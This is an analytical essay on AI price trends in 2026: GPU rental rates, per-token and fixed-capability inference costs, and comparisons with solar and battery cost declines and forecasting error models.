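SemiAnalysis predicted in the spring that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall, and for some months it was right. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100 reached $3.28 an hour in early September on Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, up 22% in a month. The newer B200 cost $6.75, about twice as much, for a little over twice the peak speed. Renters therefore paid similar amounts for the same computation on either chip, as one would expect when new chips are scarce and renters take older ones instead.

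EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. These series cover different contracts and sellers, so the drop from $3.28 to $2.74 does not prove that prices fell. The evidence from late November is clearer. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cut its Blackwell rents by almost 30%, and that Anthropic was returning chips.

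Chip rents still rose over 2026 as a whole, while the prices AI companies charge their customers fell (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). So a forecast of one cannot be used as a forecast of the other.

The people who expected lower rents correctly predicted that Blackwell chips would offer more computation for the money, but they overestimated how many there would be relative to demand. Sale prices per unit of performance had followed a fairly reliable trend over nine years, but that trend did not show what an old chip would rent for in a given month. Anyone who used it to set a one-year budget needed a wider margin than two and a half years of falling rents would have suggested.

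### Two reversals in energy prices

Solar power and batteries both had shortages that interrupted their price declines. Solar panels are made from polysilicon, a purified form of silicon, and for years panel makers relied largely on what the computer chip industry left over. When subsidies, especially in Germany, increased demand for panels in the mid-2000s, supply could not keep up. The spot price of polysilicon rose from around $30 a kilogram to more than $400 in 2008. Most manufacturers bought under longer contracts at much lower prices, so panel prices rose only slightly, but they stopped falling for about four years. Then new polysilicon plants opened just as the financial crisis reduced demand. The spot price dropped below $100 in 2009, and panel prices fell by more than half over the next few years.

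The reversal in battery prices was far smaller. In BloombergNEF's annual survey, the average price of a battery pack rose by 7% after inflation in 2022 because lithium and other materials were expensive. It was the first increase since the survey began in 2010. Prices then fell by 14% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

| Reversal | Size of the rise | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon, spot price | More than tenfold | About four years | Fell by over three-quarters in about a year |
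| Battery packs | 7% | One year | Fell by 14%, then by 20% |
| H100, one-year rental | 38% by March 2026 | At least five months | Other rental prices were falling by late November |

In both energy cases, the price of the finished product rose much less than the price of the scarce material. H100 rents are more comparable to the polysilicon spot price, because renters were bidding directly for the scarce hardware. Their 38% rise, compared with the 7% rise in battery pack prices, therefore doesn't show that the AI reversal was five times as serious.

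### A solar forecast made after a price rise

Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020. When they made the forecast, the polysilicon shortage had pushed solar costs above their long-run trend. They fitted the generalised Moore's law to all their data, which began in 1977, and forecast from the fitted line rather than from the latest cost. Their forecast cost therefore dropped sharply in the first year and then fell by about 10% a year, to 2 cents in 2030.

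This choice matters after any price shock. When a price is 40% above its trend, a forecast that starts from the fitted line will be 29% too low if the increase is permanent, while one that starts from the latest price will be 40% too high if the price returns to trend. The version of Wright's law that Way and colleagues use starts from the latest cost, so it would have given a more cautious forecast than Nagy and colleagues' in 2009.

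The shortage did end, but home solar mostly cost more than forecast. In 2020 it cost from about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in the cheapest national markets to more than 20 cents in the most expensive, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Adjusting the central forecast for inflation raises it only to 7 or 8 cents. The band of 3 to 12 cents around that forecast showed only the expected error, so results outside it are not very surprising. Still, the forecast was too low for many homes, including most in the United States.

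The forecast did better for large solar plants. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of power from these plants at about two-thirds of that from home systems, which implies 4 cents in 2020, with a range of 2 to 8. The agency's global average for new large plants that year was 5.7 cents, inside the range but above the central forecast. The original 6-cent forecast was for home systems, so its closeness to 5.7 cents doesn't show that it was accurate.

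Solar panels became about 90% cheaper over the decade, faster than the trend. Home systems also need salespeople, permits and installers, and in many countries those costs fell much less. A company that buys AI computing also pays for more than the servers. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a large data centre, so even free servers would reduce that cost by only 60%.

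### Telling a shortage from the end of a trend

While a price is rising, a temporary shortage and the end of a long decline can look the same. Production costs help to tell them apart. In a shortage, buyers bid up the price and sellers make larger profits, but production costs need not rise. Polysilicon at $400 a kilogram sold for many times what it cost to make, which is why so many companies built new plants. The rise in H100 rents is also weak evidence of higher production costs, since the owners had already paid for most of those chips. The rise in memory prices is more worrying because it makes new servers more expensive, although memory makers may also be profiting from a shortage.

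If buyers and sellers expect high prices to last, a five-year contract should cost nearly as much per year as a short one. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared contracts by annual revenue per megawatt of data-centre capacity. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, while five-year contracts brought in $10 million to $19 million, not far above the cost of building the capacity if that cost is spread over five years. This suggests that the market expected the shortage to pass. But sellers also accept less for a guaranteed customer, and some of the long contracts may date from before the price rise, so the gap probably exaggerates how temporary people thought the shortage was.

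The time needed to build new supply gives a rough idea of how long a shortage can last. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had forecast that 43 gigawatts would open in 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner expected about 25. The analysts also warn that the shortage could shift to chips, leaving finished data centres without chips to install. Prices could then stay high for longer than the construction figures suggest, even if the long-run cost of making chips did not change.

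The most direct evidence that the trend was ending would be a new generation of chips that offered little more performance per dollar than the last, even after supply had caught up with demand. One flat year would not be enough, because performance per dollar was also flat for the eighteen months before Blackwell. Epoch AI's sales data stop at the end of 2025, before most of the rise in server prices, so the 49% trend has not yet been tested against that rise.

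## The price of using an AI model

Most people who pay for AI pay a company to run a model for them, usually at a price per million tokens, rather than buying or renting chips themselves. That price depends on what chips cost, how much computation the model uses for each token, and how much profit the company takes.

A watt of solar capacity was nearly the same product in 2010 and 2020, but a million tokens bought better output in 2024 than in 2021. In late 2021, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for its language model GPT-3, which scored 44% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. By October 2024, a small Google model that scored 75% cost 7 cents per million tokens, according to Epoch AI's price data. The price fell by a factor of more than 800, which understates the gain because the newer model also scored higher.

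The number of tokens needed for a task has changed too. Reasoning models generate long intermediate work before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens. A model with half the price per token can therefore cost more per answer.

### Five prices

People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper are often talking about different prices.

| Price | What it measures | Question it answers |
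|---|---|---|
| Price per token | What a seller charges for a million tokens | How much does a unit of text cost? |
| Fixed-capability price | The lowest price of a given level of performance | How quickly does an existing ability get cheaper? |
| Frontier price | The price of running the most capable models | What does it cost to use the best AI available? |
| Cost per completed task | Everything a buyer spends to get one usable result | Is AI cheaper than paying a person? |
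| Total bill | All of a buyer's spending over a period | How much should a buyer budget? |

Simple arithmetic connects them:

cost per attempt = tokens used × price per token

cost per completed task = (cost per attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

total bill = number of completed tasks × cost per completed task

The second formula assumes that the buyer checks every attempt and retries until one works. Suppose an attempt costs $1, checking it takes $5 of an employee's time, and half the attempts succeed. Each completed task then costs $12. If the price of an attempt falls to $0.10 and nothing else changes, a completed task still costs $10.20. Most measurements of AI prices leave out the cost of checking, so they are a poor guide to the cost of finished work.

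### One mathematics test, three rates of change

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini model used about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the dollar cost of reaching that score fell by roughly a factor of three.

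GPT-5.2 used 8.6 times fewer tokens but cost only three times less, so each of its tokens must have cost about 2.9 times as much. To turn a change over eight months into a yearly rate, one raises it to the power 12/8:

3^(12/8) ≈ 5.2

The cost of reaching this score therefore fell by a factor of about 5.2 a year, or 81%. Over the same months, the number of tokens needed fell by a factor of 25 a year, while the price per token rose by a factor of almost 5 a year. Anyone watching only the price per token would have concluded that AI was quickly getting more expensive.

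The figure of 5.2 is imprecise because a "roughly threefold" saving could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5 times, which gives a yearly rate between 4 and 6.5. The comparison also covers only two models, and another model may have reached 27% more cheaply at either date. Measuring the price of a fixed capability requires finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

### Prices at a fixed score

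Epoch AI did such a search in 2025 on six benchmarks, which are standard tests for scoring models. It took a well-known model's score as a threshold, listed the successively cheaper models that matched or beat it, and fitted an exponential trend to their prices per token.

One threshold was the 33% that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, beat that score at 12 cents per million tokens. Those two prices imply that the price fell by a factor of about 27 per year. Epoch AI reports a factor of 40 because its fitted line starts above the first price and ends below the last.

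Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, prices fell by between 9 and 900 times a year. The price of matching an early GPT-3.5 model's score on a coding test fell slowest, and the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the science questions fell fastest. The 900-fold figure is extrapolated from four models released within seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, or about 60-fold. A 900-fold fall would have required that pace to continue for a full year. Epoch AI noted that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist.

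Epoch AI's newer measurement accounts for the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. It fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year in mathematics, but only 7 to 10 in the games.

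The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75 times a year at first, but only 4.7 times a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The first model to reach a score is also usually a large one, built for capability with little attention to cost, so its price is unusually easy to beat.

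The research's main example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, this cost 30 cents a question with one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents with a newer one. The price fell 725-fold, or by a factor of about 80 a year, which is six times the average rate the research found.

### Counting every token

Gundlach and colleagues also priced whole benchmarks. They recovered old token prices from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used. They then fitted an equation of this form:

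log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost for models that perform equally well. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. When the sample included all models, the fall was slower by almost a factor of two. The science questions provide the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models. The coding benchmark has only 21 prices, so its rate is much less certain.

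These rates are well below most of Epoch AI's from 2025, partly because reasoning models write longer answers. A study of token prices counts a lower price per token as a saving, even if the new model writes ten times as much. Gundlach and colleagues' data also start a year or more later than Epoch AI's, after what may have been an unusually fast early decline, and include nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. But they too found large differences between levels of performance. On the science questions, costs fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7 in the lowest.

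Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate technical progress from competition. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so companies that host one can't charge much more than the computation costs. The price of a closed model can fall just because a rival forces its owner to accept less profit. Costs for open-weight models fell a little more slowly than for closed ones. After dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute a cost reduction of about a factor of 3 per year to algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in computation needed for the same performance. Their broad definition includes better training data and distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one.

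That share depends on the hardware figure. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49 times a year instead of the older 1.3, algorithmic efficiency would account for about 2.6 times a year. The older figure may still be better here, because hosts often rent their chips and one-year H100 rents fell by about 1.3 times a year until late 2025.

Old abilities got cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues find that running the newest top models on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. On the science questions, about half the improvement in scores came with higher spending per run.

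A company that kept using AI for the same job could therefore have cut its AI costs by 80–90% a year, but one that always ran the best model on its hardest problems paid several times more each year than the year before.

### Following models or following quality

National statistics offices face the same problem with computers and software, and they have two standard methods for handling it. A matched-model index follows each product's price from month to month and averages the changes. A quality-adjusted price index corrects for differences in quality, often by estimating how much more buyers pay for better products and using that estimate to compare new products with old ones.

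*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies both methods to the same list prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The matched-model index falls by 7% a year and the quality-adjusted index by about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). An earlier version of the paper, which people still cite, reported 10% and 52%. That version included August 2026, the one month whose prices came from a different source, and much of the apparent fall in that month reflected the change of source. Models with prices in both July and August showed a median change of zero.

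To measure quality, Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability number for each model. The index then comes from a regression:

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how prices changed at a constant level of capability. In Zhu's main estimate, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost about 75% more. Suppose a developer sells a model for $2 and then releases one that is a standard deviation more capable, also for $2. The matched-model index doesn't change, since the old model still costs $2. The quality-adjusted index falls, because it treats the new model as offering the old model's capability for $2 ÷ 1.75, or $1.14.

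AI developers behave similarly. They rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and they release better models at similar prices. In Zhu's data, the average list price rose by 7% a year, so the whole decline in quality-adjusted price came from better models. Half of that decline occurred in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini first appeared in the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

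*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a similar gap over a longer period, from February 2024 to October 2026. Its quality-adjusted price fell by 71% a year. Its matched-model index fell by 14% a year if every model counts equally, but rose by 11% if heavily used models count for more, because two popular models began at promotional prices that their developers later raised. The average price buyers paid per token fell by 17% a year. Buyers evidently took most of the gain as better models rather than cheaper tokens.

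Even these quality-adjusted declines are much slower than the 5- to 13-fold yearly declines found at fixed scores, and this gap is harder to explain. A 40% decline makes a model only 1.7 times cheaper, and a 71% decline 3.4 times. One reason for the gap is that fixed-score studies follow the cheapest model, while Zhu's index weights all listings equally, including old and overpriced models that hardly anyone uses. In a subset of 56 models from 2025, weighting by use raised the yearly decline from 86% to 95%.

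That can't be the whole explanation, because prices still fell far more slowly than the other rates when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. The price per token then fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. Zhu measured this fall only from January 2025, when cheap and fairly capable models already existed, and the measure does not count tokens per task. Zhu also tried to build an index of cost per task, but it was too uncertain to show whether the cost had risen or fallen. The only token counts available came from summer 2026, and Zhu had to assume that each model had always used the same number.

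### When benchmark scores mislead

All of these studies except the matched-model indexes depend on test scores, which can overstate a model's ability. One cause is contamination, in which a benchmark's questions leak into a model's training data. A small, cheap model trained on the questions may match the score of a large model that wasn't trained on them. A fixed-score study will then record a fall in the price of an ability that the cheap model doesn't have.

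Zhu tested how much contamination could matter. Six of the ten benchmarks that tie the capability scale together behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with contamination but could have other causes. Removing all six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it reduced the estimated decline in prices. The main estimate fell from 40% to 29% a year, a difference that could be due to chance, and an estimate that treats the capability numbers as exact fell from 59% to 32%.

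Ranking models requires only the order of their scores, but a price index also depends on the distances between them. If a new model is the best on both versions of the scale but its lead is half as large on one, then on that version its buyers have received a much smaller improvement for their money.

Distillation may cause a similar error. Epoch AI acknowledges that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so some of the measured savings may disappear in ordinary use. It also considers its 2025 price study unusually vulnerable to contamination.

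### The closest match to a solar cost series

| Study | What it follows | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest token price at a fixed score | 9 to 900 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5 to 10 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Quality-adjusted token price | 3.4 |
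| Zhu | Quality-adjusted token price | 1.7 |
| Zhu | Token prices of models already on sale | 1.08 |
| Solar systems, 2010–2020 | Cost per unit of capacity | 1.18 |

Solar costs are easy to compare over time because buyers want watts, and the price per watt already accounts for improvements in how much a panel produces. A matched-model index of solar prices would follow one model of panel until the factory stopped making it, and would miss most of the progress. Zhu's figure of 7% measures the price change for a customer who never changes AI models, so it is a poor measure of how quickly AI is improving for the same reason.

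Headline comparisons of token prices can mix different classes of model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold fall, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to 10 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. That is about fourfold a year. But GPT-3 was the best model of its day, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was an economy model. The most expensive model in the same data, OpenAI's o1-pro, costs $150 per million input tokens, more than GPT-3 did.

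Gundlach and colleagues' price trend for open-weight models is probably the closest equivalent to a solar cost series. It holds performance fixed, counts every token and comes from a market where competition keeps prices near the cost of computation. Multiplying their algorithmic figure of 3 by their hardware figure of 1.3 implies that prices fall by a factor of about 4 a year, which is still much faster than solar's decline. Zhu's central estimate is also faster than solar's, but the bottom of its range, a 10% fall a year, is slower.

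Even this series leaves out the cost of training open-weight models, because the companies that host them don't pay for it. Solar prices include the equivalent cost, since the price of a panel has to cover the factory that made it. A fixed score on a science test is also less useful to a buyer than a watt of capacity, because it only stands in for the work the buyer wants. Nobody has measured how closely the cost of that work follows the cost of the score.

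### Is inference a lasting burden?

An exchange between the philosopher Toby Ord and Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain centres on the difference between the frontier price and the fixed-capability price. Ord argues that recent progress depends on spending more each time someone uses a model. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers. Inference costs money on every use, so doubling the number of customers roughly doubles the inference bill.

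Ord's argument starts with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and its developer reinforces successful attempts. He thinks it helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well. If so, customers must pay for more tokens to get the benefit.

He also argues that improving a model through reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. He cites two charts of scores on a mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Increasing inference computation 100-fold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. The scores rise with the logarithm of computation, so matching the larger gain would take two 100-fold increases in training, or a factor of 10,000.

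In a passage discussed by two users of the forum Hacker News, thelastgallon and nopinsight, Ord puts the cost of GPT-5's labour at about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. By his figures, o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its abilities, more than a human worker, and still failed half the time.

In Epoch AI's reply, Denain agrees that harder tasks often need longer outputs and that new abilities can be expensive to use at first. His main objection is that the expense doesn't last. Ord's analysis covered models that were the best available when they came out, so it could not show how cheaply later models did the same work. Denain estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. If a complex programming job cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, theRate of decline would put the price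 at $5,000 after one year and $500 after two at the faster end, or $10,000 and then $2,000 at the slower end. That difference is considerable for anyone deciding when to replace an existing method.

He is also sceptical of the factor of 10,000. OpenAI's charts had few data points and no numbers on the computation axis. Better training methods can also make reinforcement learning more productive. Denain cites an experiment in which one method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another, though the experiment used far less computation than OpenAI did. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning at the time, because it was a small part of the total training cost.

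Denain's argument is stronger for any particular task. Every fixed-score study finds that the cost of an existing ability falls quickly, including the one by Gundlach and colleagues, which also confirms that frontier prices have been rising. But a buyer who always needs the most capable model, such as a company looking for software flaws before attackers with the same tools find them, benefits little when last year's ability gets cheaper. It has to pay the high cost of each new frontier model for as long as the competition continues.

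A rising frontier price can also mean that models are doing bigger jobs. An AI that does a week's work for $100 is better value than one that does an hour's work for $5, even though its price per task is 20 times higher. Determining whether AI labour is becoming less affordable requires comparing its cost with what a person would charge for the same job.

Denain concedes that a model below a certain size may be too small to act as a capable general agent, however its developer trains it. That would set a floor on the cost of some abilities, though nobody yet knows where that floor is.

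### Falling token prices and flat bills in 2026

In 2026 token prices fell while chip rents rose. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports two price indexes based on what customers actually use. Silicon Data, which tracks AI markets, weights its index by volume. That index peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May and had fallen 54%, to under $1, by late October. Ramp, which manages corporate spending, bases its index on what businesses spend with OpenAI and Anthropic. That index peaked at $1.22 in late February and had fallen 48%.

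Measuring from a peak exaggerates a decline, and neither index holds quality constant. Silicon Data's average falls whenever customers switch to a cheaper model, even if no seller changes a price. If a company moves half its tokens from a $3 model to a 50-cent one, its average price drops from $3 to $1.75. Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, says customers moved work from frontier models to open ones, but that developers also released better models at lower prices. Ramp's index covers only two developers, so a switch to other companies' open-weight models can't directly explain its fall.

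Agents also lowered the average price per token, because they send the same text to the model repeatedly during a long job, and sellers charge much less for text they have already processed and stored. Suppose a customer pays $2 for a million new tokens, then starts using an agent that adds nine million stored tokens at 20 cents per million. The average price per million tokens falls 81%, from $2 to 38 cents, but the bill rises from $2 to $3.80.

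Because tokens have become cheaper while chips have become more expensive, some people conclude that AI companies are selling at a growing loss. Phillips takes this view and attributes part of the fall in token prices to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's post, Nils H. Lehr similarly objects that investors are subsidising AI users, so falling prices overstate technical progress. A subsidy could account for part of the decline, and that part would reverse if investors stopped paying for it. But higher chip rents and lower token prices don't prove that margins shrank. If a chip's rent rises by 20% while better software lets the chip produce three times as many tokens, the cost of each token still falls by 60%.

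Businesses' spending did not track either price. They used more tokens throughout the year, and until the summer they also spent more. Ramp found that spending stayed flat in August and September while usage kept growing, which it had not seen before. According to Phillips, spending had slowed sharply by late November.

Optimists about AI revenue often cite the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the total amount burned. Token use did increase as prices fell, but revenue rises only if the growth in use more than offsets the lower price. If the average price halves, use must more than double.

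Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, says the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending the fastest, because a fairly cheap model can now do much of their work. That supports Denain's side of the exchange with Ord, because it means some of the heaviest users don't need to pay the frontier price for everything they do. But Ramp has data only on its own customers, and by October it had recorded just two months of flat spending.

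## How far a short price trend can be extended

AI prices have fallen much faster than solar costs ever did, but most studies of AI prices cover only two or three years, while forecasters who extended the solar trend had decades of data. The second premise of the argument from clean energy is that trends did well there for reasons that aren't specific to energy. But they may have done well partly because they had already held for decades.

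### A trend with its error attached

Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for how wrong a cost trend is likely to be, given how much past data the forecaster has and how far ahead the forecast looks. They start from the generalised Moore's law and add chance. Each year, the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change in y, which is negative when costs fall), and n(t) is a shock of typical size K. This model is a random walk with drift. Its shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost by 20% this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%.

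Nobody knows the true drift. The forecaster estimates it from the last m yearly changes:

estimated μ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

The years in between cancel out, so the estimate depends only on the first and last costs. The forecaster then extends that rate from the latest cost. For a forecast h years ahead, the variance of the error is:

error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

The term h comes from future shocks, which would accumulate each year even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The term h²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. A mistake in the yearly rate repeats in every year of the forecast, so the error it causes grows in proportion to h and the variance of that error in proportion to h². More years of past data make this term smaller.

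For a five-year forecast, the bracket is 5 + 25/30, or about 5.8, with 30 years of data, and 5 + 25/3, or about 13.3, with three years. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the trend, so uncertainty about the trend accounts for about 14% of the error with 30 years of data and more than 60% with three.

Collecting prices monthly instead of yearly does not solve this, because the estimated drift still depends only on the first and last prices. Monthly data do help to measure K. A forecaster who also has to estimate K from only three yearly changes faces an infinite error variance.

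Shocks also tend to run in the same direction for more than a year. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond let a share θ of last year's shock carry over:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

The bracket h + h²/m then becomes:

[−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

They chose θ = 0.63 because it best matched the errors in their backtests. This raises the five-year figures from 5.8 to about 10.0 and from 13.3 to about 20.4. Direct estimates of θ from individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, but that value made the predicted errors too small.

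### Five years ahead from three years of prices

Suppose the price of a fixed job has fallen fivefold a year for three years, at the low end of the rates Gundlach and colleagues measured. If the trend continues, a job that costs $1,000 today will cost 32 cents in five years.

A range around that forecast requires a value for K. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K is 0.15 for solar modules, 0.38 for DRAM (the main memory in computers) and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. A value of 0.5 for AI, chosen only as an illustration, means the price falls by a factor of three to eight in a typical year. The table treats K as known and uses θ = 0.63.

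| Five-year forecast | Past data | K | 90% range around the central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 30 years | 0.15 | 2.2 times lower to 2.2 times higher |
| AI price, if it had a long record | 30 years | 0.5 | 14 times lower to 14 times higher |
| AI price | 3 years | 0.5 | 41 times lower to 41 times higher |

For the $1,000 job, the last row gives a range from less than one cent to about $13. The forecaster can be confident that the price will fall a lot but has little idea how far. A buyer could use this range to judge whether AI will do the job for less than a person who charges $50, but it is nearly useless for predicting how much money AI companies will make from such jobs.

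The short price record for AI accounts for some of the difference between solar and AI in the table, but most of the difference comes from AI's larger shocks, which would remain even if AI prices had a 30-year history.

A K of 0.5 may be too low, because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. They fitted two lines to this relationship. For a price that falls fivefold a year, one line gives a K of about 0.7 and the other about 1.2. A K of 0.7 would raise the factor of 41 to about 180. Both values of K come from extending the lines well beyond the data, since even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies, became only 2.3 times cheaper a year.

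A cruder calculation, which leaves out future shocks, produces a range similar to the example above. Gundlach and colleagues give a 90% interval of 2.4- to 11.5-fold a year for the price decline on science questions. Compounded over five years, that is a fall of between 88-fold and about 200,000-fold, compared with 76-fold to about 130,000-fold in the example.

### When the process itself changes

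All of these ranges are valid only if the true drift stays the same. If whatever was pushing prices down stops, the error can be larger than any of them.

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some of their technologies had breaks in trend. They did not model the breaks, but their tests include the resulting errors, so the method allows for breaks about as large and frequent as those technologies had. They had also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because these showed no statistically significant improvement across the whole record. Someone forecasting early in a technology's history could not have known whether to drop it. For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slower than predicted.

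For the technologies they kept, forecasts improved with more history, up to 16 years, as one would expect if the drift was fairly stable. The rate of decline in AI prices doesn't look that stable. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score initially fell 75-fold a year, but that the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Extending the initial rate would predict a 5,600-fold fall over those two years. If the rate slowed evenly, the actual fall would be about 350-fold.

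*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* claims to find a break in token prices in May 2024, when competition replaced technology as the main cause of the decline. The statistical evidence is thin because the paper uses only 60 prices. It also searches for the date with the strongest break and then applies a test meant for a date chosen in advance, which makes the result look more significant than it is. But the date is plausible, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that month at 14 cents per million input tokens and set off a price war.

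### Which technologies get cheaper quickly

Energy researchers Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt offer a partial explanation for why some technologies have long, steady cost declines and others don't. They sort technologies by design complexity and need for customisation. Design complexity is how many parts have to work together and how much they depend on one another. The need for customisation is how much each installation has to differ to suit its site, users or local rules.

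Solar panels and battery cells score low on both. A factory makes the same cell millions of times, so engineers can change one step, see the result quickly and copy the change to every production line. A nuclear plant is complex and takes years to build, so engineers get few chances to try again. Sievert and colleagues also rely on these two features to forecast young technologies.

A technology that needs a lot of customisation can become more expensive as more of it is built, as geothermal power did. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* uses costs from 206 plants and estimates that the cost rose by about 20% with each doubling of capacity, with a 90% interval of 3% to 41%. Interviews with 51 experts suggested several reasons. Developers used the hottest and most accessible sites first. Rock and water differ from one reservoir to the next, so a lesson from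 one site may not apply at another. Individual drilling crews also hold much of the knowledge, and one interviewee said a new crew takes two years to become fully effective.

By these standards, AI looks more like solar power than geothermal power. Chips are extremely complex, but factories mass-produce identical copies. A finished model needs even less customisation, because a company can copy it at almost no cost and serve the same one to millions of people. Businesses that have to fit the model into their own software and check its output need more customisation, and those costs may fall more slowly.

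AI differs from solar because developers don't learn how to build a cheaper model by copying an existing one, whereas solar manufacturers get another chance to improve their process each time they make a panel. AI researchers have to find better methods, and they will tend to find the easy ones first, much as geothermal developers used the best sites first.

### Savings that repeat and savings that run out

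AI prices fall for several reasons, and some of them can keep operating for longer than others.

| Cause of lower prices | How long it can continue |
|---|---|
| Better chips | As long as new generations offer more computation per dollar |
| Better algorithms | As long as researchers find new ideas, since each one works once |
| Distillation | As long as there are stronger models to copy |
| Fuller use of each chip | Until the chip is full |
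| Thinner profit margins | Until the price reaches the cost |

In an earlier post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divide the algorithmic savings into two groups. Some methods reduce how many of a model's parameters (its internal numbers) the computer must use for each token, and others reduce the cost of using each parameter.

The main example in the first group is the mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into parts and uses only a few of them at a time. One DeepSeek model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, which cuts the computation 18-fold. A developer can switch to this design only once, so later reductions must come from using an even smaller share of the model. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that parts below a certain size work poorly.

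In the second group, developers store each parameter with fewer binary digits. Going from 16 digits to 4 cuts the memory a model needs to a quarter, and only two more halvings are possible after that. Companies also process many customers' requests together so that chips don't sit idle. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) describes an experiment in which handling 48 requests at once instead of 8 cut the cost per request by a factor of 2.6, with diminishing returns as the number rose.

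Each of these savings runs out, but the trend can continue if researchers find new ones fast enough. Most improvements to solar panels and transistors also ran out, and costs kept falling because engineers found new ones in time. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that each further improvement takes more research effort than the last. He gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

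Competition can also lower prices by reducing profit margins, but that saving ends once the excess profit is gone, and new ideas can't renew it. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, it charged 55 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. The gap suggests that much of o1's price was profit, although DeepSeek may also have had lower costs or accepted a loss.

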